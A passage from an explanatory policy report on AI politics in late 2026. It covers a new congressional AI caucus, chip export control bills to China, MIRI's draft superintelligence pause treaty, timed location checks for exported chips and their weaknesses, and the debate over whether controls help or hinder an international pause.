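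Candidates backed by industry money don't always agree with the industry. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democrats it has supported, wants federal safeguards.

### The new Congress

On 19 November, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 other founding members. Eight of the 29 members are Republicans, including three from Utah, where the White House had helped to stop a state AI safety bill in February.

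The caucus plans to endorse bills, write new ones, and bring in developers and experts to brief members after an AI incident. It grew out of earlier cooperation. In September, Beyer led a letter in which ten members from both parties asked for quick action on AI safeguards (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Six of the ten are in the caucus.

The caucus's members include Greg Casar and Ro Khanna from the left and Jay Obernolte, who has tried to limit state AI laws. The rival networks also supported some of the members. Public First spent $1.62 million on Valerie Foushee, and Leading the Future spent $1.12 million on Ritchie Torres. The caucus could attract such a wide membership partly because it has no common bill yet and its published aims don't cover data centres, jobs or monopoly. Whitesides rejects both "doing nothing and banning AI altogether".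 Casar is helping Sanders to write a ban on superintelligence, so he will face an awkward choice if the caucus endorses something milder.

Democratic leaders have also promised to investigate AI companies, data centres, government surveillance and Nvidia's chip sales. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that Congress will issue a great many subpoenas. Left-wing populists see such investigations as a form of accountability. Some Republicans may help, since in September Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. But they will find it harder to support hearings about the Trump administration's ties to the industry.

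The Democrats haven't agreed on which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

Hashim thinks the large Democratic majorities reduce the need to compromise and expects a strong law on frontier AI in early 2027. That is plausible in the House, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 seats and can pass a bill without Republican votes. Lori Trahan is already considering going ahead with her rewritten FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments and can now restrict data centres in those states without Republican help.

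Cooperation should last longer in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats and need at least four Republicans to pass most bills. Lorenz's finding that diverse coalitions have more influence under divided government still applies, because Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. To override a veto, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, if every House member voted, as many as 31 Republican representatives.

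## Chip export controls, 2022 to December 2026

After the November elections, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, his likely Democratic successor, both supported using the annual defence bill to tighten limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, Lau and colleagues report. Anthropic and some pause advocates also wanted tighter controls, although they disagree with many hawks about what the controls are for.

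### Four reasons to control chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. American companies design the best ones, and most are made in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. China cannot make enough of its own, and security hawks want to prolong that shortage. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, who calls the shortage the "central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI.

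Some AI companies want a lead so that they can slow down without falling behind. In his proposals of 30 November, Amodei argued that stricter controls would give American companies room to develop models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These companies also compete with Chinese ones, so they would benefit from the controls even if they never slowed down.

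Progressives such as Elizabeth Warren share the hawks' worry about China but also want to restrain Nvidia, which they accuse of putting sales before the law.

Pause advocates care about chips because governments can count them. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Under the draft, described by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

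- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Countries would find their existing chips, track new ones and move large collections into monitored data centres. An unmonitored site could hold the equivalent of at most 16 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.
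- Members would restrict research into more efficient training methods, since better methods could produce a dangerous model within the limits.
- Members would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

The limit of 16 chips would make a large secret training run very slow, but inspectors would need other ways to catch medium-sized ones. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, about half an H100's advertised maximum at low precision, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations and about a week to reach 10^22.

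The draft would apply to American data centres as well as Chinese ones. Export controls cover only chips that leave the United States, so they can give hawks everything they want but give pause advocates only part of the system they need.

### How to check where a chip is

Smugglers can buy chips legally in one country and move them to another. One way to detect this is for a trusted server to send the chip a random number and time the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

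A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km from the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run straight and equipment takes time to respond. If the equipment accounted for 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within about 600 km.

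This works better in some places than in others. A server in Singapore could show that a chip wasn't in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. But a circle with a radius of 1,000 km around Taipei includes Shanghai. To rule out the mainland, a server in Taipei would need a reply within about 1 millisecond, which would put the chip within 100 km. Using several servers can also narrow the area, because the chip must be where their circles overlap.

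The method can fail in several ways:

- A late reply proves nothing, because a busy network can make a nearby chip look distant. Officials would have to repeat the test or send an inspector.
- If a smuggler copies the secret key, a computer in Singapore can sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each question to the real chip, and the extra delay would expose the trick.
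- Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond. If someone used a radio link instead of fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds would guarantee only that the chip was within 1,500 km.
- Someone could disconnect the chip, or tamper with the server that does the timing.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every check. Hawks would need rules on remote access to prevent that, and pause advocates would also need to know whether the chip was training a new model or running an existing one.

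The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling, doesn't necessarily require this test. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose from about four options, including timed location checks and periodic visits by auditors. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that auditors need to arrive at random or with very little notice, as nuclear inspectors can, or the owner will have time to move the chips.

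Rehman, a pause supporter with no legal training, also complains about the deadlines. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require basic security on exported chips, up from 180 days in the 2025 version, and stronger measures might take about four years. It would also let the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory because governments could later use it to verify compliance with a treaty. Hawks could support this too, because it would help catch smugglers.

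### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites the historian Chris Miller, who says the administration acted because the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. The administration tightened the rules in 2023. In January 2025 it announced a broader rule that would have limited chip exports worldwide, but Trump scrapped it that May.

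Trump's policy changed several times. In April 2025 he banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just below the existing limits. He allowed the sales again a few months later.

The Republican senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Pottinger, the conservative writer Oren Cass and Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed a letter supporting it. Carson argues in MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* that American laboratories need more computing power to develop the best AI. That is a good reason for a hawk to support the bill, but a pause advocate would see it as a drawback.

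The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators dropped it from the final text in December 2025.

That month Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The government would collect 25 per cent of the revenue. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review, and capped shipments to China at half of each chip's sales in the United States.

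According to Khawam, even that cap would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that no permissive policy could both be enforced and protect national security. He wanted to ban the sale of all AI chips to China.

The decision had less effect than either side expected. Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders, and both governments added conditions. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to records released by Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s to China.

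### The three bills of 2026

After the GAIN AI Act failed, Banks joined Warren to introduce a Senate version of Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved on 21 January by 42 votes to 2.

The committee's version divided chips into two groups. Before approving a sale of H200s or similar chips to China, the Commerce Department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale, which the president could veto. Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s, and Khawam counts about 300 resolutions, none of which stopped a sale. This part of the bill would therefore mostly produce delay and publicity. For more powerful chips such as Blackwells, the department would have to refuse every application.

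Sacks agreed with a social media post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. In the days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms, two of them with the same typo. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has established who organised the posts.

The table compares the three bills with the one that failed.

| Bill | Main purpose | Leading sponsors | What happened to the text |
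|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers first | Banks | Dropped from the defence bill in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Stop sales of the best chips to China and give Congress oversight of others | Mast; Banks and Warren | Gained limits on renting chips in overseas data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Detect smuggling of exported chips | Bill Huizenga (Republican) and Bill Foster (Democrat) | Deadlines became longer |
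| MATCH Act | Get allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, or extend American controls to their companies | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Companies may service restricted machines with American permission |

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, opposed the new restrictions. Anthropic supported all three bills and left the council in September (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*).

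OpenAI was less consistent. In March 2025, it asked for "strict export controls" on China. In October 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the company had stopped pushing for them. A lobbyist said there was no appetite to challenge the president. OpenAI also depended on Nvidia, which had invested $30 billion in it and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of a data centre in Ohio.

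Within weeks OpenAI moved back towards the hawks. On 5 November OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a policy blueprint for data centres. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, OpenAI argues in the blueprint that an American advantage in chips lets developers pace frontier AI responsibly and gives governments time to coordinate. A week later Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had changed its mind or only its estimate of the political risk.

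### The Nvidia affair and the defence bill

Washington had become much less friendly to Nvidia by then. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips into China.

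Huang acknowledged an affair with the woman on 8 November and resigned four days later. The board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to. Beijing called the spying allegation unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

The affair helped a campaign that was already well advanced, since the Senate's version of the defence bill had included all three measures. An analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* said momentum had clearly increased. The affair also gave Democrats a reason to investigate the administration and Republican sponsors a reason to ignore Nvidia's lobbyists.

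The administration stopped treating the bills only as an attack, though it didn't endorse them. Mast said the White House had added the provisions on overseas data centres to his bill, and officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its own rule to limit Chinese companies' remote access to restricted chips.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills to the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the bills needed, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. The same day, Huang told Scott's committee that American companies should get the best chips first. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill to require this.

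Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would now block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described the ban in an updated draft as permanent. The negotiators expected to publish the final text within days, which would settle the ban's length.

Both houses still had to pass the package and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but disputes over other issues could hold up the chip measures. The House had passed its version in July by only 219 votes to 206, and Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version because of disagreements over Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

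### Lost markets and Chinese substitutes

Opponents of the controls think they will drive customers away from American companies and give China a reason to replace those companies. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening in China, where Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

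Advanced chips are harder to copy than satellites were, because very few companies make the necessary machines. The MATCH Act is meant to keep those machines out of China, but it depends on the cooperation of companies that profit from selling them there. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Huawei's growth is hard to attribute to American controls alone. When Washington was willing to sell the H20, Beijing told companies not to buy it, probably in part to protect domestic chipmakers. Chip counts also exaggerate how far China has caught up, since Huawei's chips are considerably weaker than Nvidia's.

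The industry's objection to tracking chips has become less convincing. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can report a chip's location. The announcement makes it harder to argue that basic location tracking is impossible, though a skilled smuggler might still be able to evade the software.

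Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware is no longer enough of a bottleneck, because smugglers get around the controls and companies such as DeepSeek get more out of the chips they have. Chatham House would add limits on training and checks on who can use frontier models through the cloud. Pause advocates could use much of that system too, although Chatham House proposes it to control adversaries' access.

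### Does the case depend on superintelligence?

The Brookings essay, published in February 2026, argues that the right policy depends on whether superintelligence is near and needs the best chips. If so, a delay of a few years could let the United States reach it first and gain a permanent advantage. If superintelligence isn't near, it says, strict controls shut American companies out of their largest foreign market for little gain. The essay takes the second view because AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall".

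The capability results later in 2026 contradict that reading of progress, though they don't show that superintelligence is near. The policy also depends less on the forecast than Brookings suggests. A hawk who expects no superintelligence might still want to keep the Chinese army from running thousands of hacking agents. A pause advocate who thinks superintelligence is near wants neither country to reach it first, so the permanent advantage Brookings describes would not reassure her.

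Some critics on the left think safety advocates have made the danger worse. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* accuses think tanks linked to effective altruism of using their access to the Biden White House to present AI as an arms race. Its main example is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received money from Open Philanthropy. Former staff of the center held senior posts when the government wrote the 2022 rules, and several had publicly argued for using export controls to slow Chinese AI.

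This is good evidence that they influenced the details. It doesn't show that the government would have imposed no controls without them, because hawks had their own reasons to want controls. Jacobin's criticism is harder to answer when it concerns the argument's effect. Reformers who defend the controls in Washington as a way to beat China strengthen the case against any agreement that would help China, including one that made AI safer.

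### If Beijing offered limits for chips

If China offered to accept verified limits on training in return for the United States selling it advanced chips and accepting the same limits, supporters of export controls would have to choose between their reasons for supporting them. The dialogue the two governments announced in September includes no such bargain.

Pause advocates would have the strongest reason to accept. In its summary of the draft treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls access to permitted AI infrastructure a "natural incentive" for countries to join. Pause advocates would insist on strict limits and on inspectors reaching the data centres before the chips arrived.

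Most hawks would refuse. The chips could still run existing models for the Chinese army, and equal limits on training would stop the United States from extending its lead. China might also leave the agreement once it had the chips. If the 880,000 chips approved by May each did 10^15 useful operations a second and could work together, they would pass MIRI's limit in about 19 minutes and reach 10^26 operations in about 32 hours. Because the chips would belong to many companies, reaching those totals would take longer, but probably not long enough to give Washington time to negotiate.

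Amodei would probably want the limits but refuse to trade chips for them, since he wants to stop China from buying or remotely renting advanced chips. OpenAI is freer to accept such a trade because its argument is about gaining time for international coordination, though it has not said what it would trade.

Progressives would split over the deal. Sanders wants a treaty with China and might accept chip sales to get one. Warren wants no advanced chips sent to China, and the deal would also give Nvidia a large new source of revenue. Nvidia and its accelerationist allies would welcome the sales but oppose the limits.

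A safer version would let Chinese companies rent chips in monitored data centres outside China, so that the United States could cut them off if China broke the agreement, but the AI OVERWATCH Act and the November rule aim to restrict such access. If the final law also kept the committee version's ban on exceptions, a president who wanted to offer Blackwells would first have to ask Congress to change the law.

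### Would controls help or hinder a joint pause?

Supporters of a pause disagree about whether to back export controls while no treaty exists. Those in favor argue that the United States needs something to offer China, and it can't offer chips it has already sold. They also argue that controls on equipment keep production in a few factories, which makes new chips easier to count. If the talks fail, they say, a longer American lead at least gives companies time they could use to work on safety.

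The other side fears that controls will make China less willing to negotiate and less dependent on American chips. No American server could locate the chips of Chinese companies that switch to Huawei. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that a treaty will be harder to verify if the chip supply chain becomes less concentrated. Controls could also cause harm sooner. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Kasanmascheff, thinks the MATCH Act could endanger the trade truce between the US and China and lead China to restrict exports of rare earths and magnets.

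China's behaviour is consistent with both views. It lobbied hard for more powerful chips during the Biden administration, which suggests they would be valuable in a negotiation. In 2025 and 2026 it discouraged its companies from buying the H20 and H200. McGuire considers this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but China may also have decided that depending on American chips was too risky.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a treaty is. People who think there is little chance of one value the US lead and worry less about offending Beijing, while those who see a treaty as the only real hope have more to lose from a law that makes one harder to negotiate. Both could accept controls that Congress promised to relax if China agreed to verified limits, but most hawks would oppose that condition because it would give up the lead they want to keep.
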